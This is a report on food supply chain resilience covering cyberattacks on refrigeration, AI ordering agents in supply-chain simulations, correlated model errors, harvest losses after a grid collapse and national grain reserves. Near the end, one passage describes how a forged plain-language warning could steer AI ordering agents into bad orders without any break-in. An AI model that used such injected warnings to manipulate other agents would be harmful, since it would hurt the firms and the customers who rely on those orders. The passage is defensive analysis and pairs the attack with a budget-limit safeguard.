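The Romanian and French views may be compatible. ICTjournal's *Cyberattaques contre des systèmes frigorifiques* (2026) reports that France's accusation does not extend to the later attacks in other countries, and Poireault adds that it also leaves out the blood service. An Iranian unit could have attacked France in October, and someone else could have copied the idea in November, after three weeks of news coverage had publicized it. France's case is the best supported of the three, but only for October. Euronews' *Hot freezers, lost GPS and fake bombs* (2026)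 reported that by 22 November investigators had linked only three of the incidents in an industry group's tally of that month's cyberattacks to a culprit.

The attacker's motive affects how companies can protect themselves. A ransomware gang wants its victim to be able to recover after paying. The French government described the October attack as pure sabotage, in which the attacker doesn't offer recovery in exchange for payment.

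### Why the damage stayed small

At the blood service, monitoring equipment independent of the controllers detected the change, and staff acted before any blood products spoiled. A separate thermometer with its own alarm is a simple device that would also detect when a controller was reporting false temperatures. French supermarkets lost food for hours on a Sunday night, which suggests that many had no such alarm, or nobody close enough to respond. The blood service has more reason to pay for both an alarm and nearby staff, because blood is much harder to replace than frozen food.

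Alarms alone would not have been enough to protect the food at 700 sites. If ordinary breakdowns put one French supermarket in a thousand out of action on a typical night (an invented rate), refrigeration contractors would have about ten urgent calls. On 12 October they would have had 70 times as many, and a contractor with several affected customers could not have visited them all before morning. Staff who knew how to switch off the heating by hand could have saved some of the food without waiting.

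Spoiled stock was also easier to replace than a failed supplier. The warehouses and lorries were still working, so a shop could refill its cabinets once they were clean and cold again. In the meantime it could sell tinned food, bread and fruit. If the affected shops were of average size and lost all their chilled and frozen food, the other 93% of French supermarkets would have had to sell about 7.5% more of these foods to make up the difference, which they could probably have managed for a few days.

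Most customers therefore had another shop nearby with working freezers. If the attack had struck shops at random, a town with two supermarkets would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of losing refrigeration in both. The risk was higher where one contractor had installed the same controller in both shops and left both open to the internet.

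## AI that forecasts, orders and allocates food

Freezers at rival French supermarkets stopped working on the same night in October 2026 because the chains had bought refrigeration controllers from the same few makers. Grocers also buy ordering software from a small number of vendors, which have begun to build on a small number of AI models. A shop can use whatever manual fallback it still has if the software stops, but if the software keeps running and makes the same mistake at every chain, people may not notice until the shelves are empty or the surplus is rotting.

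### What the software decides and what people decide

Grocery Outlet, an American discount chain, buys whatever goods manufacturers will sell cheaply, so its range changes constantly. Chain Store Age's *Grocery Outlet AI-enables store ordering* reports that the chain is introducing Afresh's ordering system for groceries, general merchandise, meat and produce in its more than 500 independently operated shops. Afresh's system works with probabilities, so it can suggest a quantity for a product the shop has never sold, whereas an ordinary forecasting program needs a sales history for each product. The software calculates the order, and staff can change it before sending it.

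Without the system, a shop could go back to ordering by eye, though that is harder with so many unfamiliar products. Grocery Outlet had a similar problem after it replaced its main business systems in August 2023, in a project unrelated to AI. For months, shop operators had trouble seeing their stock and placing orders. The shops stayed open, but the company's profit margin fell.

At Albertsons, AI models predict how much stock will reach each shop on a given day, so that shops can have enough staff to unload it. Fortune (2025) reports that products now reach the shelves 15% faster. Managers remain responsible for staffing. If the models fail, deliveries still arrive, but the food may wait longer in the back room.

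Walmart's negotiating agents from Pactum AI can agree terms with small suppliers by themselves, within limits that Walmart's buyers set. An outage of a few days would hardly affect the shops, because existing contracts would continue. The harm from an outage therefore depends less on the AI's independence than on how often the firm needs a new decision, which for fresh food is almost every day.

### How a small rise in demand becomes a large one

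Suppose customers buy 100 cases of soup a week. The shop, its wholesaler and the soup factory each try to hold one week's stock, based on the latest week's orders. In week 2, customers start buying 110 cases. The shop orders 120: 110 to replace what it sold and 10 to raise its stock. The wholesaler sees orders rise by 20, so it orders 140: 120 to replace what it sold and 20 to raise its stock. The factory sees orders rise by 40, so it makes 180.

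| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In the bullwhip effect, small changes in demand grow into large swings in orders further up the supply chain. In one example, sales rose by 10% and stayed there, but the factory raised production by 80% and then cut it to 40% below the old level, even though nobody panicked or made an arithmetical mistake. Researchers measure the effect by dividing the variance of a firm's orders by the variance of customer demand. A ratio above 1 means that the firm's orders vary more than demand does.

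The soup firms caused the swing by basing their stock targets on recent orders. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) lists three other causes from earlier research: ordering in large batches, changing prices, and rationing, which leads buyers to ask for more than they need. AI can add to any of these. Heritage Grocers Group, for example, uses AI to expand its price promotions, according to Retail Dive, and promotions make customers buy in bursts. People also tend to forget goods they have ordered but not yet received, and so order them again.

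### Language models in the beer game

The beer game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and decide each week how much to order. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take weeks. Holding stock costs money, and failing to fill an order usually costs more. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes how human players hoard and overreact, which produces the bullwhip effect.

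*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Older models such as GPT-4o mini had about twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students' without any special preparation, and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, were 77% lower. With live customer demand and a fixed budget for each player, the better models saved 50–80%.

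Some runs cost much more than these averages. Each model played the same 25 weeks 30 times, with the same customer demand. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. If its average was 33% below the students', the students averaged about 5,900. A firm that replaced its planners with this model would usually save money but occasionally do much worse than before.

To find where the variation came from, Long and colleagues held customer demand at four units every week. Orders still differed from run to run, and the differences grew towards the factory, so the models must have created them. Asking the model for the same decision 100 times and using the most common answer did not help. Training on simulated supply chains cut Qwen's average cost from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of its worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. However, that training combined the experience of all four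 companies. Extreme orders persisted when each company's model learned only from its own costs, and real grocers and their suppliers rarely show each other their costs.

Joo and colleagues tested models from late 2026 in a similar game with an import port and a typhoon. On day 11, every company receives the same warning of a 50% chance that the port will close. An update on day 15 raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%, and the port then either closes for three days from day 17 or stays open. They compared the models with a standard formula that tops up stock, including goods on the way, to a fixed level each day, and with a rule that imitates human players. During a warning, both raise the importer's target by the expected shortage, which is the probability of closure times the 12 units that a closure would hold up.

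| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather, compared with the formula | Extra units ordered when the storm heads for the port | Effect of the warnings on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | – | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| Rule imitating people | +116% | 8.6 | −6.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | 33.1 | +169.4 |

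The AI models did well in normal weather. Their orders varied less than customer demand at every company, whereas the rule imitating people had a bullwhip ratio of 3.76 at the factory. The warnings led three of the four models to order about two to four times as much extra stock as the formula, and their retailers and wholesalers stocked up even though the port does not supply them directly. On average, no AI-run chain saved money from the warnings, even when the port did close. The higher costs for Terra and Sol could be chance, because there were only ten sequences of customer demand, but Opus and Sonnet had higher costs in all ten.

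Sonnet lost the most, although it did not order the most. When the port was about to close, its wholesaler drew stock from the importer, which could not replace it, and the importer's unfilled orders tripled. Stocking up for an expected shortage had created one, much as it did in the rice market in 2008. Joo and colleagues ran every model at a low reasoning effort, so the same models might order more sensibly at a higher setting.

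In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had three small models run a four-company chain for 12 rounds, with and without a fire at the supplier. Orders swung widely even in ordinary conditions. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the supplier's was 13 to 179 times. The models often ordered nothing for a while and then a lot at once, although the game gave them no reason to order in batches. A standard formula that updated its forecast from recent orders also did badly, with the same ratios at about 6 for the retailer and 41 for the supplier, so the game's rules explain part of the difference from Joo and colleagues' results. Chance also explains part of it, since one company's ratio was 8 in one run and 134 in another with the same game, model and demand.

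Customers hardly noticed the swings, because the shops filled at least 94% of demand in every game. The swings mainly cost money. With fresh food they would also cause waste, which neither the beer game nor Amar's version includes. A grocer's forecasts usually come from statistical models trained on its own sales, so the experiments are most relevant to a firm that lets a general language model choose the quantities itself.

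### When a better model makes everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can spread through a uniform crop, as happened with maize in 1970. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

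In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it.

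In an invented example, two grocers are each looking for a strawberry grower. Three growers have room for one new customer each, and would earn a grocer £10,000, £2,000 and nothing respectively. A grocer's own buyer ranks the three correctly 70% of the time and in exactly reverse order the rest of the time, while a shared AI model ranks them correctly 80% of the time.

| Who ranks the growers | Average profit |
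|---|---|
| Both grocers use their own buyer | £5,130 each |
| One uses the AI, the other its own buyer | £5,820 with the AI, £4,820 without |
| Both use the AI | £5,000 each |

Each grocer gains by switching to the AI, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, its mistakes lead one to choose the worst grower and the other the middle one 20% of the time, so the best grower gets no new customer. Two independent buyers both miss the best grower only 9% of the time, because when one misses it, the other often chooses it.

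The loss in this example is only 2.5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on such losses in this kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt another common objection, that a single algorithm shuts more people out of every job. But they find that a variety of algorithms makes better use of information, provided each is about as good as the single one would be.

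### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A grocer that chooses a different AI company from its rivals may still make the same mistakes as they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often more than 350 models made the same errors. In one set of exam questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies.

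*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate when they judge which of two answers is better. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open one. A firm that wants an independent check may therefore get a better one from a somewhat weaker model than from a second leading model.

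Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Some of those 17 may be mistakes in the answer key, but a simple formula based on pairs would still be a poor way to plan for a food supply chain's worst week.

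Forecasting is closer to what grocers do. If *N* forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as good as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 past events and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which would make the three worth about 1.2. That is probably too pessimistic. Spiro subtracts the outcome, 1 or 0, from each forecast, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, however independently they worked.

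None of these tests involved food. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also applies only when firms compete for something that only one of them can have. Grocers ordering milk on an ordinary day do not compete in this way, but in an emergency they compete for the same spare lorries and the same rival wholesaler.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated that kind of competition in road freight. Fifty AI agents, each with one load a day, chose among 20 haulage companies. In one simulated market, GPT agents sent 34 to 38 of their 50 first requests to the same haulier, which could carry only a few loads. Claude and Gemini agents favoured the same haulier, and mixing the three models had no clear effect. The hauliers still carried about 90% of loads over the month, because each agent also named a second and third choice. But the most popular hauliers raised their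 prices, and the average price that shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96.

Fifty identical copies of a simple fixed formula did much worse, getting only 23% of their loads carried with all 20 hauliers to choose from. The formula gave every shipper the same list, whereas language models share a favourite but vary in their other choices. Replacing an old shared formula with AI could therefore make a joint failure among food firms less likely.

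### Three ways to fail together

#### An event that the training data did not contain

British grocery sales in the four weeks to 22 March 2020 were 20.6% higher than a year earlier, according to the market researcher Kantar, as households prepared for lockdown. Forecasting programs had been trained on data from years without a pandemic, so planners had to correct their forecasts by hand.

Such a program can order too little when demand rises and too much when it falls. A common method moves the forecast a fifth of the way towards each week's actual sales. Suppose sales of pasta are normally 100 packets a week, double to 200 for three weeks, and then fall to 80 while people eat what they bought. The forecasts for those four weeks are 100, 120, 136 and 149. In the first week the shop has half of what it needs, and in the fourth it orders almost twice what it needs. Every chain that uses a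 similar method makes both mistakes in the same weeks, and the bullwhip effect passes them on to the factories.

A language model can read the news and may predict the change from it. It is less clear whether the model would place sensible orders, given how the models in the typhoon game reacted to warnings.

#### A false or corrupted data feed

Many grocers use weather forecasts to predict sales of salad, ice cream and barbecue meat. If a shared supplier wrongly forecast a heatwave, their programs could all order too much of these foods, and the orders would look like real demand to the factories. For food ordering, this danger is still an inference.

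In the typhoon experiment, an early warning raised the costs of the four AI-run chains by 5–14% of their normal level, even when forecasters later lowered the risk to 30% and the port stayed open. Those warnings were genuine, and their stated probabilities were correct on average. A corrupted feed would probably do more damage, because it would look certain and nobody would withdraw it. However, people can easily check a false weather feed by looking outside, and a buyer who sees an order for ten times the usual amount of lettuce may well stop it.

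#### An outage at one provider

Food firms have already lost access to shared software run by a supplier, as Morrisons did when ransomware hit Blue Yonder. On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business disrupted McDonald's ordering app and many services outside food. These cases suggest, but do not show, that the failure of an AI model used by several grocers could cause a shortage. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which concerns British finance, points out that no single firm can see such a shared dependency on its own.

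How the ordering software handles an outage may matter as much as the outage. In Amar's first round, 22 of 288 requests to one model and 8 of 288 to another failed, either through rate limits or because the model used up its allowance before answering. The game treated each failure as an order for nothing. Amar discovered this only by checking the records, and changed the game to log failed requests separately. A supermarket system with the same flaw would order no bread from the bakery, and the order would look like a normal decision. Repeating last week's order would be a safer default for most food.

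### Food that the database does not recognise

Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, argues that digital systems have gained a kind of authority over food. If a database cannot confirm a shipment, nobody can release, insure or legally sell it, so food that is physically present becomes unusable. Firms abandon manual procedures to save money and stop training staff to override the system. He describes a "stress test" in which loaded lorries wait for release codes that fail, and after about 72 hours people have to step in but no longer know how.

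One of his two examples is the attack on JBS, whose plants stopped although the animals, workers and buildings were all there. But they stopped because JBS had switched off its own systems, not because a database didn't recognise the food.

His other example, attacks on American grocery distributors, fits better because UNFI's customers could not get food that was already in its warehouses. But the obstacle was mostly practical rather than legal, and UNFI's staff still knew how to process orders by hand.

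Border controls support his argument better than either of these. In May 2024 *The Guardian* reported that faults in British government computer systems had held lorries of perishable food from the EU for up to 20 hours. The lorries were at the port and the drivers were ready, but officials could not clear the food.

Alzuhair is right where a law or an insurer requires a digital record. Elsewhere, firms have been better at improvising than he suggests. His point about training will matter more as the people who remember the paper system retire.

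### The case that AI makes supply safer

The same experiments also contain good evidence for AI. In normal conditions, the late-2026 models smoothed out swings that human players reliably create. In the beer game, the trained model's costs in its worst run were lower than its average costs before training. Grocers who would otherwise rely on an overworked planner with a spreadsheet should take these results seriously.

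AI can also reroute goods quickly if it has the right information. When Ezaki and colleagues showed the agents how much room each haulier had left that day, the agents spread their loads from the start. Concentration on the three most popular hauliers fell by a third, failed deliveries almost disappeared, and the shippers' net benefit roughly doubled, from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit of freight. No one had to change the models or mix vendors. If wholesalers published their spare capacity during an emergency, grocers' ordering agents could presumably do the same, although wholesalers may not want competitors to see it.

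There is less measured evidence from real food firms. The 15% improvement at Albertsons applies to ordinary days, when lorries arrive as planned. Monitoring freezers or conveyors for early signs of failure is a sensible use of AI, but most published figures for the savings come from vendors, and a program that detects a worn compressor may not detect an intruder who sends the freezer a normal command. For now, the claim that AI speeds recovery from a serious disruption is based mainly on simulations.

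### More flaws found, and more to fix

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, for both attackers and defenders. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

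Large software companies can keep up with newly found flaws, at least for now. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 alone, more than in any previous full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Smaller suppliers and volunteers find it harder. In Anthropic's public list of flaws discovered by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, though many of the reports may be recent.

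Food companies also have to install a fix before it protects them. Most of the exposed Danfoss panels in France still lacked fixes that were more than a year old, so an AI that found the flaws earlier would probably not have saved the frozen food. Freezers, grain dryers and packing lines often run for 15 years or more on software that operators are reluctant to update during a busy season, so finding flaws faster probably helps attackers more than defenders in this part of the chain. It may help defenders more in a grocer's office systems, which can update overnight.

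AI ordering also gives attackers a new target. The agents in the typhoon game read a plain-language warning and changed their orders the same day. Someone who forged such a warning could change the orders without breaking into the ordering system. A budget limit on each order, like the one that cut GPT-5 mini's costs by a quarter in the beer game, would contain the damage whether the warning was forged or wrong.

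## A long loss of electricity and networks: harvests and stocks

UNFI needed about three weeks to recover from an attack in 2025, and no other attack on a food firm has emptied shelves for much longer. The effects of a failure lasting months can only be estimated with models. The most detailed model of harvests assumes a worldwide loss of electricity, a far larger event than any attack on a food company, but it shows how much of a modern harvest depends on industry and so how long stocks might have to last.

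### A world without fertiliser factories

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023), Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues estimated how far yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall if electricity grids failed worldwide. These four crops supply 57% of the calories people eat. Most of the team belong to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that studies how to feed people after global catastrophes.

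A long loss of electricity and networks could result from nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse can wreck electronics; an extreme solar storm; coordinated cyberattacks on many grids; or a pandemic so deadly that power workers stay at home. Recovery could be slow because manufacturers often build large transformers to order, which takes 12 to 24 months.

In the first year, farmers use up what is already in store. After that they have almost nothing from industry.

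| Input | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertiliser | 12% of normal | None |
| Pesticides | About 10% of normal | None |
| Farm machinery | As normal | None |
| Irrigation | Only where it needs no powered pumps | Same |
| Manure | Only from working cattle | Same |

Moersdorf and colleagues assume that farms get the world's diesel stocks and essential transport gets the petrol. This leaves little margin. The diesel stocks are equal to about 147 million tonnes of oil, while farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, and most lorries also run on diesel.

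Manure would replace little of the fertiliser. The model has one working animal for every five hectares, and each animal produces about 40 kg of nitrogen a year, or 8 kg per hectare. American maize growers commonly apply around 150 kg per hectare.

### How the model works and what it predicts

Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into squares about 9 km across. For each square they had the yields of around 2010, the inputs that farmers used, and the climate and soil. They then fitted an equation for each crop:

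$$\ln(\text{expected yield}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

Each *x* is an input or a local condition, and each β measures how strongly that *x* is associated with higher yields. Because of the logarithm, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation alone would cut a yield by 40%, and losing machinery alone would cut it by 20%, losing both would leave 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the yield. To simulate the catastrophe, the researchers put the reduced inputs into the fitted equation.

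| Crop | Yield loss, first year | Yield loss, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do best at first because they take nitrogen from the air, but they suffer heavy losses once the tractors stop. Regions that farm with the most inputs lose the largest share of their harvest. North America and Oceania lose about 30% in the first year and almost 48% later. Losses in Europe and South America rise from about 25% to 44%, and parts of Central Europe could lose 75%. Losses over the two periods average 32% in Asia and 26% in Africa, and change little from the first period to the second.

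Nothing on this scale has happened in modern times. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) examined harvests from 1961 to 2023 and found that world production rarely fell by more than 5%. In a single country's worst year, production typically fell by about 30%, close to the fall in the model's first year, but other countries could then export to it.

### Are the estimates too high or too low?

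Moersdorf and colleagues think, with good reason, that their estimates of the losses are probably too low. They had no usable data on seed, for example, but most maize farmers buy new hybrid seed every year, and the firms that breed it would have stopped work. Their equation also fits worst where yields are already low, and tends to predict yields that are too high there. The scenario would create those low-yield conditions everywhere else.

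Another problem is that the model changes the yield per hectare but not the farmed area. At one animal for every five hectares, Iowa would need nearly 1.9 million trained cattle to work its maize and soybean land. Farmers there would more likely leave many fields unplanted.

However, one feature of the method overstates losses. The researchers compare the yield predicted after the catastrophe with farmers' actual yield, and count any gain as zero. Suppose two equal areas yield 6 and 4 tonnes per hectare, and the equation predicts 5 for both in normal times. Even without a catastrophe, the method would show a 17% loss in the first area and no gain in the second, which is a loss of 10% of the combined harvest. The published results must contain some of this error, but it is hard to tell how much.

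The equation also compares different places, and well-supplied farms tend to have better advice, roads and credit. Some of the apparent effect of fertiliser may come from these advantages. For rice, the equation predicts that yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which the researchers find surprising.

Other estimates differ considerably. *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021), an earlier thesis version of the study, estimated losses of 10–30% in the first year and 34–43% later. Older work by the same circle of researchers suggested a fall of 60%. The ranking of regions is probably more reliable than any of the percentages.

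### Food would stop moving first

The model assumes that lorries still bring farmers their supplies and take food to the people who need it, which is optimistic without electricity. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled these deliveries for the United States in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*. Their model links the grid, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, and they checked it against the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019.

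If a cyberattack badly damaged the American grid and repairs took weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if food were shared fairly. If recovery from an electromagnetic pulse took a year, the model predicts famine. So in a long blackout, people could go hungry well before the next harvest fell short.

Trade would also shrink. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, applied the later-year yield losses to trade in the four crops and found that most countries would lose 25–50% of their imports. They assume that a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its harvest, which looks optimistic given the export bans of 2008. For example, if a country that grows 100 tonnes, eats 70 and exports 30 lost 30% of its crop, it would still export 21 tonnes in the model, but it would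 have nothing left to export if its government fed its own people first.

These follow-up studies also come largely from ALLFED's researchers, so they do not amount to an independent check.

### How far is this from a cyberattack on a food firm?

Cyberattacks on power grids have so far come nowhere near causing a year-long global blackout. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines an attack costing $100 billion. Such an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid so far. That is 700 million person-days without power. A year without power for 8 billion people would be 2.9 trillion person-days, about 4,000 times as many.

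For an attack like the one on JBS to end in the harvests that Moersdorf and colleagues describe, several more things would have to fail:

1. The attackers would have to reach the electricity grid. A meatpacker's or grocer's computers do not control power stations, so this would be a separate attack on a different industry.
2. They would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace. Engineers can usually restart an undamaged grid within days.
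3. They would have to do this in most industrial countries at once. Otherwise the countries that still had power could export fertiliser, fuel and spare parts.
4. The outage would have to outlast the fertiliser and fuel in store.

GovAI found no single technical obstacle to the $100 billion attack. The hard part seems to be coordinating different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. AI agents might make that easier, though the states most capable of such an attack would also have to fear retaliation. Johansmeyer (2025) is more sceptical in *Lights Out*, stressing that no hostile state has ever caused society-wide blackouts and unrest this way. Even ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* accepts that cyberattacks have so far been small by comparison, and that a solar storm like that of 1859, the strongest on record, would be unlikely to cause such a loss directly.

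A blackout of days or weeks in one country is much easier to imagine. The British government lists a national power outage among the unlikely events that could make the food supply fail.

### Three days at home, and not much in the shop

British supermarkets keep little or no stock on site beyond what is on the shelves, according to *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits the British government. Manufacturers and cold stores hold more. But about half of the country's food passes through the cold chain, and frozen food is a poor reserve against a power cut because it thaws once the backup generators run out of diesel. The five to ten days of grain and flour at British mills and bakeries would not spoil, but nobody could mill or bake much of it. UNFI's 29 days of stock in the United States would last longer, except for the chilled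 and frozen goods.

Food at home is the only stock that does not depend on any other part of the supply chain still working. In a 2025 government survey, 66% of British respondents had enough food that needed no cooking or refrigeration to last their household about three days. The other third would be shopping on the first day, and if each of them tried to buy three days' food, shops would need about one extra day's supplies. They have no back-room stock to draw on.

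### Four months of grain, much of it in the wrong place

World grain stocks look far more reassuring. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) forecasts that they will equal 32.4% of a year's use, or about 118 days, at the end of the 2026/27 season. Stocks are lowest at the end of a season, just before the new harvest.

Who holds the grain matters as much as the total. China has about half of the world's stocks and is unlikely to sell much of them in a crisis. For maize and other coarse grains, FAO put world stocks in 2025/26 at 23.6% of annual use. It put stocks in the main exporting countries at only 12.9% of what they use and export in a year, or 47 days' worth. Part of the increase in stocks in 2026 is wheat that has piled up in Russia and Ukraine because of export disruptions, and buyers abroad can't use it unless it can be shipped.

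The world's total stocks would cover the modelled losses for about a year. Losses of wheat, maize and rice, weighted by the size of the harvests, average about a third in the first year, almost exactly the amount in stock. In the second year the losses average 45% and the stocks are gone. There might still be enough grain in total, because people eat only about two-fifths of the world's cereals directly, and animals and industry use most of the rest. But people would also have lost most of their meat and milk, and grain meant for cattle in Nebraska, for example, would have to reach people in Cairo without a working grid.

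### What Finland, Norway and others keep

The Finnish government owns enough grain to last about nine months. Private companies store it under contracts that the government puts out to tender every four years, and a small share of the tax on energy funds the reserve. If each of Finland's 5.6 million people eats 80 kg of grain a year (a round figure), the reserve is about 340,000 tonnes. At €200 a tonne, the grain costs €67 million, or €12 per person, before storage.

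Norway closed its grain reserve in the early 2000s and decided to rebuild it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 it contracted companies to store a first 30,000 tonnes, with a goal of 82,500 tonnes by 2029 and a budget of about 63 million kroner a year. The full reserve would hold about 15 kg of grain per person, enough for a little over two months at the same rate of eating, and would cost each person about 11 kroner (€1) a year. Switzerland instead requires private firms to hold three to four months of staples such as grain, rice, sugar and cooking oil, and shoppers pay for this through slightly higher prices.

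Sweden has begun to build a state grain reserve and is considering mobile mills to go with it. Wheat is not much use to a family with no flour mill and no oven, so a country that stores only grain still has the harder problem of turning it into food.

### Should Britain hold a public reserve?

Britain has no comparable reserve, and the food policy professor Tim Lang has made the best-known case for changing this. In *Just in Case*, a report to the National Preparedness Commission, an independent group of crisis planners, Lang, Neumann and So (2025) want Britain to move from just-in-time supply to holding larger stocks. They also want the government to tell people what food to store, how to keep it safely and how to prepare it in an emergency. The report counts 12,284 supermarkets that depend on 131 distribution centres, a concentration that leaves them a "sitting duck" for drones or cyberattacks,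 according to *UK must stockpile food in readiness for climate shocks or war*, a news article reposted on e-mc2.gr.

Each centre serves about 94 shops on average, so losing one building would affect fewer than 1% of supermarkets. Other centres could take over some of its deliveries. Defra, the government department responsible for food, has given a similar reason for not designating any single food site as critical. Lang's worry is more convincing for software that all of a chain's centres share.

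The usual objection to public reserves is cost. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that buying grain on a large scale could raise world prices and leave poor people hungrier now, and that a catastrophe lasting years would require more food than anyone can safely store. Economists add that merchants store grain partly because they hope to sell it at a high price in a shortage. If the government promises to sell cheaply then, merchants will store less, so a public reserve increases total stocks by less than the amount it holds.

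Britain can also buy food from all over the world, and in recent disruptions this mostly worked without government help. In 2024 Defra decided that a full emergency food plan would cost too much for such an unlikely risk. The National Audit Office criticised Defra for deciding this without first working out how much risk it was willing to accept.

A reserve the size of Finland's or Norway's costs each person about as much as a few loaves of bread, so cost is a weak objection to it, though a strong one to storing years of food. For the failures in this report, the better objection is that a grain reserve would not have helped UNFI, JBS or the Co-op process or deliver the food and animals they already had. A national reserve is meant for a blockade, a war or a failed harvest. It also helps only if someone can use the time it provides. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025)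 considers the opposite catastrophe, in which farming stops but factories survive. In that case, the large American food reserves would give industry time to start making food in other ways.

Food stored at home would help in either kind of emergency and costs the state almost nothing, but households need money and cupboard space for it, and the poorest have the least of both. If every household raised its store from three days to seven over a year, grocers would sell about 1% more than usual, but if they all tried to do it in the first weekend of a blackout, grocers would need four extra days' worth of food at once.

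## Rules and fallback measures

Stored food gives a company limited time to get its warehouse, feed mill or freezers working again. Most food companies have been free to decide how well to prepare for this, but the European Union now gives some of them legal duties. The British government has chosen to leave food out of its new cybersecurity bill, and American plans for the sector consist mainly of reports and exercises.

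### The European Union: factories and wholesalers, but not shops

The EU's main cybersecurity law is the NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission was still pursuing 19 of the 27 for missing the deadline, including France and the Netherlands. Finland's law took effect on 8 April 2025. The Finnish Food Authority's *Cybersecurity Directive (NIS2) in the food industry* explains which food companies have to comply.

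The law covers companies in wholesale distribution or industrial processing that have at least 50 employees, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. It doesn't cover shops, farms, feed mills, storage or transport. Covered companies must manage their cyber risks, which includes keeping backups and planning how to work through an outage. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of detecting a serious incident, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and submit a final report, normally within another month. Only the few food companies that count as "essential" face checks before anything has gone wrong.

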